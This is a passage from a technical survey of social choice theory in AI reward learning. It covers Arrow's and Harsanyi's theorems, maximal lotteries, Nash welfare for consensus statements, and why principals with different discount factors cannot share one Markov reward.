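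With such even data, each voter's loss depends only on the length of the reward's weight vector and the angle between that vector and the voter's own. Suppose the fitted weight vector points against a direction that every voter likes. Tilting it towards that direction, without changing its length, reduces its angle to every voter's vector. This lowers every voter's loss, so the original weights were not the best fit.

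PMC can still fail under these conditions, and the Pareto condition can also fail if lengths vary with direction. Developers can equalise lengths by rescaling, but covering all directions may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons a finite dataset would need.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead uses an algorithm built on linear programs, and reports that it produces fewer violations of both conditions than linear Bradley-Terry fitting on synthetic and real data. This result is useful but weaker than a guarantee.

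### Cycles that no reward can fit

Even a perfectly flexible reward model has to rank responses without cycles. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, measure what this costs. In their setting, each annotator has private utilities and chooses with Bradley-Terry noise. The reward can be any function of a representation, the list of features that the model extracts from a response. They compare its loss with that of an ideal predictor that knows the true share of choices for every pair, and split the excess exactly into two parts:

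- **Embedding loss** arises when the representation gives different responses the same features, so that the model can't tell them apart.
- **Agreement cost** arises when no single set of scores can reproduce the preferences that remain visible.

Suppose two thirds of choices favour y₁ over y₂, two thirds favour y₂ over y₃, and two thirds favour y₃ over y₁. Fitting each preference requires a score difference of ln 2, so the differences around the cycle would have to sum to 3 ln 2. But score differences around any cycle sum to zero, so no reward can fit all three preferences.

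Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the excess loss with one term for each part. As the representation becomes richer, the embedding term falls, while a lower bound on the amount of cycling rises. They conclude that a representation of intermediate size may be best. In experiments on synthetic data and on people's preferences among jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate size.

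If a richer representation keeps all the distinctions of a coarser one, the model can still use any reward that the coarser one allowed, so the lowest achievable loss can't rise. In the example with y₁, y₂ and y₃, the best excess is about 0.057 per comparison of two different responses, whether the model distinguishes all three responses or treats y₁ and y₃ as the same. The richer representation only moves the excess from embedding loss to agreement cost. If the loss is lowest at an intermediate size, the cause is presumably imperfect fitting or restrictions on the reward. A developer can still use the decomposition to see how much of the error better features could remove.

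### What Arrow's theorem implies for human feedback

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Arrow's theorem to annotators' rankings of trajectories (sequences of prompts and responses). Mishra concludes that no unique voting rule can align a model through RLHF while treating annotators equally.

Arrow's theorem rules out only methods that meet all of his conditions, so it doesn't make democratic training impossible. Bradley-Terry fitting with free scores treats all annotators equally, and the theorem doesn't rule it out because it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Many other rules also treat annotators equally, and they can produce different models from the same annotators. This supports Mishra's recommendation that developers disclose which rule they use.

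Neither training on frequencies nor outputting a score is enough by itself to put RLHF outside Arrow's theorem. Arrow's profiles already determine what share of people prefer a to b, and IIA forbids using the shares for other pairs to rank a against b. A score implies a complete, transitive ranking, which is the kind of output the theorem covers.

Choice frequencies add information if they reflect strength of preference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if an annotator chooses a over b nine times in ten, their scores for the two options differ by about 2.2. If they choose a six times in ten, the scores differ by about 0.4. Comparing these differences between annotators assumes that both are equally noisy. This is an interpersonal comparison, and Dong and colleagues build it into their model by giving everyone the same noise.

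Linear rewards also restrict the rankings that annotators and the group can have. The restriction on annotators can weaken Arrow's assumption of an unrestricted domain. Ge and colleagues found that the restriction on the group can make even unanimous preferences hard to respect.

Mishra also uses Sen's theorem to argue that RLHF can respect the private preferences of at most one annotator. In his example, annotator A ranks three outputs 3, 1, 2 and annotator B ranks them 2, 3, 1. He finds a contradiction, but the group ranking 2, 3, 1 respects both rights he describes and the only unanimous preference, 3 over 1. Sen's conflict would appear if B's ranking were 1, 2, 3. Even then, the conflict applies to choosing one output for everyone, and a model that knows who is asking can give different people different answers.

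### Learning from a sample

Developers see only some people's opinions on some questions. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, models this by drawing random pairs of one person and one issue. A mechanism must then choose the group's position on every issue from a set of permitted combinations, such as those a language model can express.

If every issue is a yes-or-no question, majority voting on a large enough sample comes close to the best permitted combination for the whole population. The required sample size grows roughly in proportion to the complexity of the permitted set and with the inverse square of the tolerated error.

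An impossibility like Arrow's returns when issues have three or more outcomes. Qiu proves that if every combination is permitted, no mechanism can satisfy probabilistic versions of the Pareto condition and IIA as well as a condition on how its decisions converge as the sample grows. A stronger theorem covers linked issues, where the impossibility comes from a cyclic structure in at least one of them. More data can therefore reduce sampling error but not remove the conflict between the conditions.

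### Maximal lotteries

A developer can accept that group preferences may be cyclic and, instead of fitting scores, look for a lottery that no other lottery beats. Peter Fishburn's *maximal lotteries* have this property. According to Hollender and Kraiczy, Nash learning from human feedback, a more recent method for training language models, has the same solution.

Mishra gives a profile that shows how it works. Of the annotators, 30 per cent rank three trajectories 1, 2, 3, another 45 per cent rank them 2, 3, 1, and the remaining 25 per cent rank them 3, 1, 2. The majorities form a cycle:

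- 1 beats 2 by 55 to 45, a margin of 10 points.
- 2 beats 3 by 75 to 25, a margin of 50.
- 3 beats 1 by 70 to 30, a margin of 40.

Let x, y and z be the probabilities of choosing 1, 2 and 3. The lottery should at least tie, on average, with each trajectory:

- Against 1, it gains 40z and loses 10y, so y = 4z.
- Against 2, it gains 10x and loses 50z, so x = 5z.
- Against 3, it gains 50y and loses 40x, which balances if y = 4z and x = 5z.

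The probabilities add up to 1, so the lottery chooses trajectory 1 with probability 0.5, trajectory 2 with probability 0.4 and trajectory 3 with probability 0.1. It ties with every trajectory and therefore with every other lottery.

Bradley-Terry fitting with free scores would give a very different result. The Borda scores per annotator are 0.85 for trajectory 1, 1.20 for trajectory 2 and 0.95 for trajectory 3, so the most probable trajectory under the maximal lottery gets the lowest reward. A model that maximises reward always produces trajectory 2, although 55 per cent of annotators prefer trajectory 1 to it.

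A maximal lottery always exists, because finding one means solving a two-player game in which both sides have the same options. It never chooses a response if everyone prefers some other available response. The preferred response does at least as well against everything else and wins the direct comparison, so moving probability from the worse response to the preferred one would produce a lottery that beats the original.

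The drawback is that the group has no ranking and no reward function to pass to a standard planning algorithm. The comparison between lotteries is the one Brandl and Brandt derived, so it ignores how strongly people prefer one result to another.

### Markov decision contests

*Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to policies. Its *Markov decision contest* has the states, actions and probabilities of an MDP, but replaces the reward with a preference margin M. For any two state-action pairs, M is positive if the first is better, and swapping the pairs reverses its sign.

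To compare two policies, one draws a combination from each according to how often the policy produces it in the long run, and takes the average margin. A policy is optimal if this average is not negative against any other policy. With one state and the three trajectories above as actions, the optimal policy is the lottery just calculated. Over many steps, the lottery's probabilities become shares of time, so each group gets its favourite part of the time.

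Colaço Carr and colleagues assume that every fixed deterministic policy eventually settles into a single set of recurring states, so the starting point doesn't affect long-run averages. Under this assumption, they prove that some optimal policy depends only on the current state, though it may need to randomise. They can also find such a policy with a linear program instead of listing every deterministic policy. With 20 states and 4 actions, the program has 101 variables, while there are about a trillion deterministic policies to list.

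For larger problems, they offer an iterative algorithm whose distance from the optimum shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K over K rounds, provided the process also doesn't cycle through its states at regular intervals. They tested versions of the algorithm against an earlier method on 13 simulated robot tasks. In 12 of them, the new algorithm's confidence interval for learning efficiency was above the earlier method's or overlapped it. Overlap is weak evidence of an improvement, and only two of the tasks had cyclic preferences.

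The contest also has the problem of judging a plan step by step. Suppose that at each step the robot can either serve one of Alice, Bob and Carla, which gives that person 6 and the others 0, or compromise, which gives each of them 1. Two of the three prefer the compromise to serving the third. If M records these majorities, always compromising beats every other policy, and everyone gets 1 per step. Taking turns would give everyone an average of 2 per step, so the contest's optimal policy violates weak Pareto, even though the three never all prefer one option to another at any single step.

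The annotators would notice this if they compared whole histories, since all three prefer one turn each to three compromises. Earlier methods use such comparisons, but they cover only a fixed number of steps and don't guarantee that a policy without memory does as well as one with memory.

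## Harsanyi's theorem and the weighted sum of values

A maximal lottery leaves the group without a reward function. If the group wants one, its preferences have to meet the expected-utility axioms, and this leaves it little choice. The economist Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, made three assumptions:

- Each principal's preferences over lotteries meet the expected-utility axioms.
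- The group's preferences meet them too, and everyone uses the same probabilities.
- Pareto indifference holds, so the group is indifferent whenever every principal is.

He proved that the group's value must then be a weighted sum of the principals' values plus a constant:

V_G = c + w_A V_A + w_B V_B + …

Pitis applies the theorem to policies in an MDP and points out that the weights are the same in every state. Suppose instead that the group's reward counted Alice double in the kitchen and Bob double in the garage. Alice doesn't care whether she earns a reward of 1 in the kitchen or in the garage at the same step, and Bob gets nothing either way. But the group would score the kitchen at 2 and the garage at 1, which violates Pareto indifference.

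The theorem also requires everyone to share the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2016) explain that it doesn't extend to people with different beliefs, a case that a later section covers.

### Why only a sum will do

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove the theorem with an example about dividing fruit between two people. A similar argument works for the robot and needs only Pareto indifference. Suppose a robot that stays switched off is worth 0 to both Alice and Bob. One policy serves only Alice and is worth 1 to her and 0 to him, and another serves only Bob and is worth 0 to her and 1 to him. Policy X is worth 0.6 to Alice and 0.8 to Bob. Now compare two lotteries:

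- **Together.** The robot follows X with probability 0.5 and stays off otherwise.
- **Separately.** The robot serves only Alice with probability 0.3, serves only Bob with probability 0.4, and stays off with probability 0.3.

Each lottery is worth 0.3 to Alice and 0.4 to Bob, so both people are indifferent, and by Pareto indifference so is the group. Set the group's value for the switched-off robot to 0, and let w_A and w_B be its values for serving only Alice and only Bob. Since the group values a lottery at its expected value:

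0.5 × V_G(X) = 0.3 w_A + 0.4 w_B, and so V_G(X) = 0.6 w_A + 0.8 w_B

The same steps work for any other policy whose values lie between 0 and 1, and the argument extends to values outside that range. If the group gives the switched-off robot a value other than 0, that value becomes the constant c.

A group that dislikes inequality might prefer the first lottery, because in it either both people gain or neither does. Pareto indifference rules out this preference, since neither person cares whether the other gains at the same time. Anyone who thinks the group should care has to reject one of Harsanyi's assumptions.

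The argument also assumes that the robot can serve one person without serving the other. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi relied on an assumption of this kind in 1955 but stated it only in 1992. Other proofs don't need this assumption, but without it the weights may not be unique. For example, if each policy has the same value for Alice as for Bob, weights of 1 and 0 give the same ranking as weights of 0 and 1.

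### The signs of the weights

Pareto indifference allows any weight to be negative, while strong Pareto requires every weight to be positive. For example, suppose Bob doesn't care whether the robot serves only Alice or stays off, and Alice prefers to be served. The group must then prefer that the robot serve Alice, so Alice's weight w_A must be above 0. Weak Pareto allows zero weights but not negative ones. If w_A were negative, the group would reject a policy that gave Alice a large gain and Bob a tiny one, even though both wanted it.

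*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) extends the theorem to people who are unsure of their own tastes. Each person has a set of utility functions and finds one lottery at least as good as another only if every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. Earlier work showed that under the usual Pareto condition, each of the group's utility functions is a weighted sum, with no negative weights, of one function from each person's set. But the group could still ignore some functions that people consider plausible.

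To handle cases of doubt, Kurata and Nakamura add the condition that if nobody finds p at least as good as q, the group doesn't either. Provided that there is at least one pair of outcomes that everyone is sure about and ranks the same way, the group must then keep a weighted sum for every way of picking one function per person. With both conditions, if all members share the same doubts, the group has exactly those doubts too.

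### Why Arrow's theorem still stands

Harsanyi's theorem concerns one fixed profile of preferences. Arrow's IIA is a condition on how the group's rankings in different profiles relate, so it has no role in Harsanyi's argument.

Suppose the group weights Alice and Bob equally on Monday. On Tuesday, Bob changes his mind about gardening, and the group multiplies his weight by 50. The group meets all of Harsanyi's conditions on both days. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) therefore describes the weights as arbitrary. An aggregation rule has to choose weights for every profile, and Arrow's conditions then conflict again, even if everyone meets the expected-utility axioms.

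Mongin (1994) reports that this gap was part of Amartya Sen's case against Harsanyi. Sen thought an argument for utilitarianism should fix the weights independently of the utilities being added, and in particular should set them all to 1. But equal weights are meaningful only once someone has chosen a unit of utility for each person, for example by rescaling everyone's values to run from 0 to 1.

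Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by assuming that we can compare people's levels of well-being. They add a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level. Everyone then has the same utility function, up to a constant that doesn't affect comparisons.

Harsanyi thought that a rational and impartial person must act as if making interpersonal comparisons, even without enough facts to support them. He compared this to decisions under uncertainty, where a rational person must act as if assigning probabilities. By this analogy, anyone who uses the sum must make these comparisons, but the analogy doesn't help a designer decide whether Bob's weight should be 1 or 50.

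### Is the sum utilitarian?

Sen also questioned whether Harsanyi's sum has much to do with utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being. The utilities in the theorem represent choices among lotteries and may not be proportional to well-being.

Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. If Alice and Bob both have a well-being of 5, their utilities add up to about 4.47. If one has 10 and the other 0, the utilities add up to about 3.16. Total well-being is 10 in both cases, yet the group prefers the equal outcome. This is *prioritarianism*, the view that a gain matters more when the person who receives it is worse off. Both prioritarianism and utilitarianism satisfy Harsanyi's conditions.

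Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen that Harsanyi needs a further premise connecting utility to well-being. They still value the theorem because it links attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality. If Alice's utility is the square root of her well-being, she would refuse to exchange a well-being of 5 for an even chance of 10 or 0. The group must then be equally averse to giving one person 10 and the other 0 rather than giving both 5. If people should be neutral about risks to their own well-being, the group should be neutral about inequality.

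Greaves defends Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. She argues that before decision theory, nobody had settled what it meant for one gain in well-being to be twice as large as another. Utilities derived from lotteries give this a meaning, so she considers the dispute to be about words. She accepts the separate criticism that Harsanyi established only a *weighted* utilitarianism.

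Her defence is weaker if other measures of well-being are credible. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list six, including the number of years in a given state that are as good as one year in a better state. If these measures conflict with people's choices among lotteries, it matters which measure we add up. A designer who learns Alice's reward function from her choices can use Harsanyi's theorem to justify a weighted sum, but has no grounds for calling the result total well-being.

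### A single Markov reward

If all principals share the discount factor γ, the robot doesn't have to compute their values separately. Let r_A(t) and r_B(t) be Alice's and Bob's rewards at step t:

w_A V_A + w_B V_B = w_A E[Σ γᵗ r_A(t)] + w_B E[Σ γᵗ r_B(t)]

= E[Σ γᵗ (w_A r_A(t) + w_B r_B(t))]

The expression in the inner brackets is the group's reward, which is Markov because each part depends only on the current state and action. For example, if cooking now gives Alice a reward of 3 and Bob a reward of 1, and their weights are 1 and 2, the group's reward is 5. The constant c is the same for every policy, so the robot can ignore it.

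The second line holds only if Alice and Bob share a discount factor. If they discounted differently, the relative weight of their rewards would change at every step, as in the earlier example with factors of 0.9 and 0.5. Pitis shows that the discount factor can vary with the state and action, as long as it varies in the same way for everyone.

With a single Markov reward, some optimal policy ignores the past. The robot can plan efficiently, but it has no reason to keep track of whose turn it is. In the earlier chore example, the sum was the same for taking turns as for making Alice do the chore twice.

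### Diamond's coin toss

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's assumption that the group's preferences satisfy the independence axiom. Segal illustrates the objection in *Randomization and fairness axioms and objections* with two people, here called Alice and Bob, who need the same kidney. For each of them, getting the kidney is worth 1 and going without is worth 0.

Giving the kidney to Alice produces a sum of 1, and so does giving it to Bob. A fair coin toss is worth 0.5 to each of them, so its sum is also 1. Under Harsanyi's theorem, a group that is indifferent between giving the kidney to Alice and giving it to Bob must also be indifferent between either choice and the toss. *Fairness and risk attitudes* quotes Diamond, who thought the toss was better because it gives both people a "fair shake".

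That article also compares the two plans for each outcome of the toss. If the coin lands heads, Alice gets the kidney under both plans. If it lands tails, the toss gives the kidney to Bob instead, which the group considers equally good. The toss therefore never leads to a better result, so a group that prefers it must value something other than who gets the kidney.

Defenders of Harsanyi reply that we have described the outcomes too coarsely. "Bob goes without after losing a fair toss" may be better than "Bob goes without because nobody gave him a chance". If these are different outcomes, preferring the toss doesn't violate independence. *Fairness and risk attitudes* accepts that Diamond's view requires careful descriptions, but leaves open at this point whether anyone can give them without contradiction. The axioms apply to every lottery over the outcomes, including one that yields "Bob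 loses a fair toss" for certain, and it's unclear what that lottery would be.

In an MDP, a designer could add to the state a record of whether a coin was tossed, and reward the robot for tossing it. If Alice and Bob care about having a fair chance, that reward belongs in their values, and Harsanyi's sum already includes it. But if neither of them cares, they are indifferent between Alice getting the kidney with a toss and without one, while the group prefers the toss. Redescribing the outcomes then preserves independence but violates Pareto indifference.

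### Giving up independence for fairness

The group can instead agree with Diamond and drop the independence axiom. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal (1992) also reject it. One simple option is to maximise Nash welfare, here the product of the principals' values. *Quantifying Inefficiency* credits its definition to Kaneko and Nakamura (1979). The product ranks a coin toss above both of its possible results. This was an objection to the product earlier, but Diamond wants this ranking.

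This creates a problem once the coin has landed. If Alice wins and the robot recalculates, giving her the kidney has a product of 0 and a new toss has a product of 0.25, so it tosses again. The same happens after every toss, and the robot never hands over the kidney. To avoid this, it has to remember that Bob has already had his chance.

For policies, the values are again gains over a benchmark. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms. The policies' values form a convex set if the robot can randomise, so standard methods for convex optimisation apply. Let π* be the best policy, and suppose it gives all n principals a positive value. Then for any other policy π:

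V₁(π)/V₁(π*) + V₂(π)/V₂(π*) + … + Vₙ(π)/Vₙ(π*) ≤ n

If the left side were larger than n, moving a little probability from π* to π would raise the sum of logarithms. So no change of policy from π* produces percentage gains that add up to more than the percentage losses. Engineers call this *proportional fairness*, and Hall and colleagues cite its use in sharing Internet capacity.

The inequality also means that π* maximises a weighted sum of people's values, in which each person's weight is 1 divided by their value under π*. A person who does well under π* therefore gets a smaller weight. Under Nash welfare these weights depend on which policies are available, whereas Harsanyi's group keeps the same weights when the available policies change.

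### Consensus statements and the core

Maximizing Nash welfare also protects groups of principals who might otherwise be outvoted. Suppose Alice and Bob value statement X at 1 and statement Y at 0, while Carla values X at 0 and Y at 1. The sum of their values is highest if the robot always chooses X, which gives Carla a value of 0. Nash welfare is highest if the robot chooses X with probability 2/3 and Y with probability 1/3.

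A lottery is in the *ex-ante core* if no coalition can do better with its proportional share of the probability. Carla is a third of the group, so she can put a third of the probability on Y, which is worth 1/3 to her. That is more than the 0 she gets from the sum but no more than she gets under Nash welfare.

The same is true of every coalition if values are never negative. Suppose k of the n principals could do better with their share by following π. Then (k/n)Vᵢ(π) would be at least Vᵢ(π*) for every member, and larger for at least one. Each member's ratio Vᵢ(π)/Vᵢ(π*) would be at least n/k, and the k ratios would add up to more than n, which contradicts the inequality above.

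*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) applies this guarantee to statements that a language model writes on behalf of people who disagree. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). Each person has a separate language model that represents their opinion, and their utility for a complete statement is the probability that this model assigns to it.

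Their method first finds the lottery over complete statements that maximises Nash welfare, then turns it into a policy for choosing tokens. Among the statements that begin with the text so far, the policy gives each possible next token a probability equal to the share of the lottery's probability held by statements that continue with it. If statements beginning with "We" have a combined probability of 0.5, and those beginning with "We should" have a combined probability of 0.2, the policy follows "We" with "should" with probability 0.4. Choosing tokens this way reproduces the original lottery exactly, so the result stays in the core.

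Blair and Larson tested this on an artificial problem with three possible tokens at each of four steps, which makes 81 statements. They generated the agents' preferences at random and varied how strongly each agent favoured some tokens over others. For every coalition, they computed the largest factor by which all its members could improve using their share of the probability. Under the Nash policy this factor never rose above 1, so no coalition could improve on it for all its members. Coalitions could improve greatly on the policy that maximised the sum, and their possible improvement on a uniform choice among statements grew steadily as preferences became stronger.

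The experiment confirms the mathematics but involves no real opinions. The guarantee protects people only as far as the language models represent them, and the evidence that they do is modest. Blair and Larson used data from 42 people who had written about abortion and rated five statements. A model's probabilities predicted a person's ratings better when the model was given more of that person's writing, but even with the full text the correlation was somewhat low.

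Long statements are also difficult, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. Choosing whole blocks of tokens reduces this number, but the guarantee then covers only statements made from those blocks. In the worst case, the blocks exclude the best statements, and Nash welfare can fall below its true maximum by an arbitrarily large factor.

If people need one statement instead of a lottery, Blair and Larson look for the one that is best for the worst-off person, though they have no guarantee for this case. They measured how improbable each statement was under the least satisfied person's model, where lower scores are better. Their best search method averaged 2.87 over three topics, compared with 6.35 for picking the best of four ordinary samples. The search optimised the same measure used to judge it, so some advantage was to be expected.

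### When past gains change the fair choice

If a whole policy is judged by Nash welfare, the right action can depend on who gained earlier. Suppose the robot chooses in the evening between giving Alice 3 and giving Bob 2. It had no control over what they gained in the morning, and nobody discounts the future.

| Morning gains (Alice, Bob) | Evening choice | Totals | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
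| 5, 1 | Alice gets 3 | 8, 1 | 9 | 8 |
| 5, 1 | Bob gets 2 | 5, 3 | 8 | 15 |
| 1, 5 | Alice gets 3 | 4, 5 | 9 | 20 |
| 1, 5 | Bob gets 2 | 1, 7 | 8 | 7 |

Maximising the sum always favours Alice in the evening. Maximising the product instead favours whoever had less in the morning, and no random mixture of the two choices does better. No Markov reward can produce this behaviour if the state records only that it is evening, so the state must also include the running totals. If the robot ignored the morning and maximised the product of the evening's gains alone, it would toss a fair coin in both cases.

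When the morning's outcome depends on chance, the designer also has to decide whether to multiply before or after averaging. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Alice or Bob gains 1 in the morning, and the robot can give 1 to either of them in the evening. If the robot serves whoever lost the toss, each person has an expected total of 1. The expected totals are the same if it serves the winner, but one person then ends up with 2 and the other with 0. The product of the expected totals is 1 for both plans, so it doesn't distinguish them.

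The expected product does, because the final totals multiply to 1 if the robot serves the loser and to 0 if it serves the winner. A group that maximises the expected product satisfies the independence axiom but violates Pareto indifference, because Alice and Bob are each indifferent between the two plans. It also sees no benefit in Diamond's coin toss, since the product is 0 whoever gets the kidney.

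## Why principals with different discount factors cannot share one Markov reward

Adding up Alice's and Bob's rewards gives the group a single Markov reward only if they share a discount factor. Pitis uses an example he calls the Procrastinator's Peril to show what can happen when discount factors differ. Every day, an agent chooses between work and play, and its situation never changes, so the MDP has one state and two actions. The principals are two objectives, play and work. Playing earns a reward of 0.5 under the play objective, whose discount factor is 0.5 because the pleasure of play lies mostly in the present. Working earns 0.3 under the work objective, whose discount factor is 0.9 because the benefits of work come later.

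The agent ranks plans by the sum of the two values:

| Plan | Value for play | Value for work | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

Playing for exactly one day is best. Play adds 0.5 today and work adds 0.3, but after discounting, tomorrow's play is worth 0.25 and tomorrow's work is worth 0.27.

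When tomorrow comes, the agent faces the same table. If it works out the best plan again, it again decides to play for one day and work from then on. It does this every day and never starts work, so it ends up with the lowest sum in the table. (Only a few plans do worse, such as working today and playing ever after, which is worth 0.80.)

Looking ahead helped the voters in an earlier section, but here it isn't enough to get the agent to work. Playing today gives more than working today, whether the agent expects to play from tomorrow onward (1.00 versus 0.80) or to work from tomorrow onward (3.20 versus 3.00). The agent has a reason to work today only if tomorrow's choice depends on today's.

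Always playing is still Pareto-efficient, because any other plan gives the play objective less. The case against procrastinating therefore depends on comparing the two values, as summing them does. By that measure, always working is better than always playing, by 3.00 to 1.00. The agent would make this same judgment every day but still play.

To carry out the best plan, the agent has to remember whether it has already played. Without memory, it can only play with the same probability every day. Flipping a fair coin each day gives 0.50 for play and 1.50 for work. The best plan, playing once and then always working, dominates this because it gives 0.50 for play and 2.70 for work. When principals share a discount factor, policies that ignore the past can reach every achievable combination of values. Here, the only points they reach on the Pareto frontier are its two ends, always playing and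 always working.

A single Markov reward can't produce the best plan either, unless it makes every plan equally good. With one state, the problem is the same every day, so if playing is optimal today and working is optimal tomorrow, both are optimal on any day. Adding the two rewards makes the agent play forever, whatever its discount factor, because the combined reward is 0.5 for playing and 0.3 for working. Rewarding only work gives a sum of 3.00, which is 0.20 below the best. Pitis leaves open how large such losses can be in general.

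### The premises of Pitis's theorem

Pitis proves that changing the weights in the sum would not have solved the problem. His theorem concerns *prospects*, each of which is a starting state together with a policy to follow from there. It has five stated premises:

- **Expected utility.** Each principal's preferences over lotteries of prospects meet the expected-utility axioms, and so do the group's.
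- **Time consistency.** Take two plans that start with the same action. The principals and the group each prefer the first plan today if and only if they prefer the rest of it once that action is over.
- **Pareto indifference.** This is the condition from before, applied to prospects.
- **Unrestricted domain.** The aggregation rule works for any principals whose preferences meet the first two premises, however much their patience differs.
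- **Sensitivity.** For each principal, some change in that principal's preferences would change the group's, even if everyone else's stayed the same.

No aggregation rule meets all of these if there are at least three policies, none of which is a random mixture of the other two.

The theorem also assumes that the group's preferences from a given state don't depend on how the agent got there. This less visible premise comes from the definition of a prospect, which includes a starting state but no history, and Pitis discusses it only after the proof. In the work-and-play example, it rules out the preference the agent needs, which is to work if it has already played and to play if it hasn't.

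Expected utility and time consistency together imply that a value has the recursive form from the first section, the current reward plus γ times the value of what follows, even though no discount factor appears in the premises. If the group also satisfies these two premises, it must have a Markov reward and a γ of its own.

### Expanding one difference in two ways

Suppose the robot is about to do the laundry and will then follow either X or Y. Let D_A be Alice's value for X minus her value for Y once the laundry is done, and let D_B be the same difference for Bob. The proof calculates how much the group prefers "laundry, then X" to "laundry, then Y" before the robot starts.

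By Harsanyi's theorem, the group's value is a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's values. If we write out this sum first and then expand each person's value by one step, the rewards for the laundry cancel, and the difference is:

w_A γ_A D_A + w_B γ_B D_B

If we instead expand the group's own value by one step first and then apply Harsanyi's theorem to what follows, we get:

γ_G (w_A D_A + w_B D_B)

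Both expressions describe the same difference, so they must be equal. We can choose X and Y so that Alice is indifferent between them but Bob isn't. Her terms then disappear, leaving w_B γ_B D_B = γ_G w_B D_B. Bob's weight is nonzero by sensitivity, so γ_G = γ_B. Likewise, a pair for which only Bob is indifferent gives γ_G = γ_A. Both equations can hold only if Alice and Bob have the same discount factor.

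Lotteries make it easy to find such pairs. Suppose three policies are possible after the laundry, with these values:

| Policy | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Cook | 10 | 0 |
| Clean | 4 | 5 |
| Repair | 0 | 10 |

A lottery with a 0.4 probability of cooking and a 0.6 probability of repairing is worth 4 to Alice and 6 to Bob, so only Bob prefers it to cleaning. If both probabilities are 0.5, it is worth 5 to each, and only Alice prefers it to cleaning.

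Let both weights be 1, and let the discount factors be 0.9 for Alice and 0.5 for Bob. After the laundry, each lottery is worth 1 more to the group than cleaning. Before the laundry, the first lottery is worth 0.5 more than cleaning and the second 0.9 more. No single discount factor can reduce a difference of 1 to both 0.5 and 0.9.

The mismatch can also reverse a choice. If the lottery gives a 0.2 probability of cooking, it is worth 2 to Alice and 8 to Bob. After the laundry, the group prefers it to cleaning, by 10 to 9. Before the laundry, the lottery is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 5.8 and cleaning is worth 0.9 × 4 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.1. The robot would start the laundry with a plan to clean afterwards, then choose the lottery once the laundry was done.

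### What each premise contributes

The contradiction arises within a single preference profile, so dropping independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) does not avoid it, as it does in Arrow's theorem. Restricting the domain of preferences helps only if it excludes differences in patience. Pitis notes that earlier work on merging several MDPs into one assumed a common discount factor without justifying it.

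If we drop the sensitivity condition, the group can adopt Alice's discount factor and ignore Bob's preferences. With more than two principals, it could count the preferences of everyone who shares Alice's discount factor and ignore the rest.

Replacing Pareto indifference with strong Pareto would not make a shared Markov reward possible. The theorem already covers group preferences that give some members' preferences negative weight, and strong Pareto would only rule these out.

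One could also impose the same discount factor on everyone. Harsanyi's theorem already requires the principals to use the same probabilities, and Pitis asks whether there might also be an "objective" time preference. If there were, the robot could avoid the conflict by discounting all of Alice's and Bob's rewards at that rate, but it would then be serving preferences they don't have. It could strictly prefer one of two plans when both people, using their own discount factors, were indifferent. A later section covers reasons for weakening unanimity in this way.

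Pitis gives up the premise about history. The second expansion uses the same weights after the laundry as before it. If the weights can depend on what the robot has done, the two expressions can agree, as the next section explains.

Pitis also applies the result, on practical grounds, to systems that choose at random, such as language models. If a system is more likely to choose options with higher values, we can treat the option it chooses more often as the one it prefers. Developers often combine such systems by adding their values, and the same conflict arises if the combined objectives have different discount factors.

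### Present bias in groups of consistent people

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, credit the economists Marglin (1963) and Feldstein (1964) with observing that a planner has no obvious fixed discount rate to use for people who differ in patience. Such differences are likely even within a marriage. Jackson and Yariv cite an estimate from Canadian data that the wife of a 65-year-old man can expect about 50 per cent more years of life than her husband, which gives her more reason to value savings.

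In one published example, a couple called Constantine and Patience have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8, share everything they consume and enjoy it equally. They can have something worth 10 to each of them today or something worth 15 to each tomorrow. Today's option has a total value of 20, and tomorrow's has a total discounted value of 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so the couple choose today's option.

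If both options come a day later, the totals are 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 and 15 × (0.5² + 0.8²) = 13.35, so the couple plan to wait for the 15. The next day, they face the original choice and take the 10. Neither person would have changed their mind alone, because Constantine always prefers the 10 and Patience always prefers the 15.

The sum behaves as if its discount factor rises with delay. We can calculate the couple's factor for one extra day of waiting by dividing the total value of a reward on the later day by its total value on the earlier one:

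| Extra day of waiting | Couple's discount factor |
|---|---|
| From today to tomorrow | 0.65 |
| From day 1 to day 2 | 0.68 |
| From day 2 to day 3 | 0.72 |
| From day 5 to day 6 | 0.77 |
| From day 10 to day 11 | 0.80 |

Waiting for 15 instead of taking 10 is worthwhile if the factor is above 2/3, as it is in every row except the first. Constantine's part of the total shrinks faster than Patience's, so the couple's factor approaches hers for distant days.

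Economists call this pattern *present bias*. A present-biased decision-maker is less patient about choices in the near future than about the same choices further in the future. Jackson and Yariv prove that any weighted sum of people's utilities is present-biased if at least two people with different discount factors have positive weights and everyone gets the same utility from the same consumption at a given moment.

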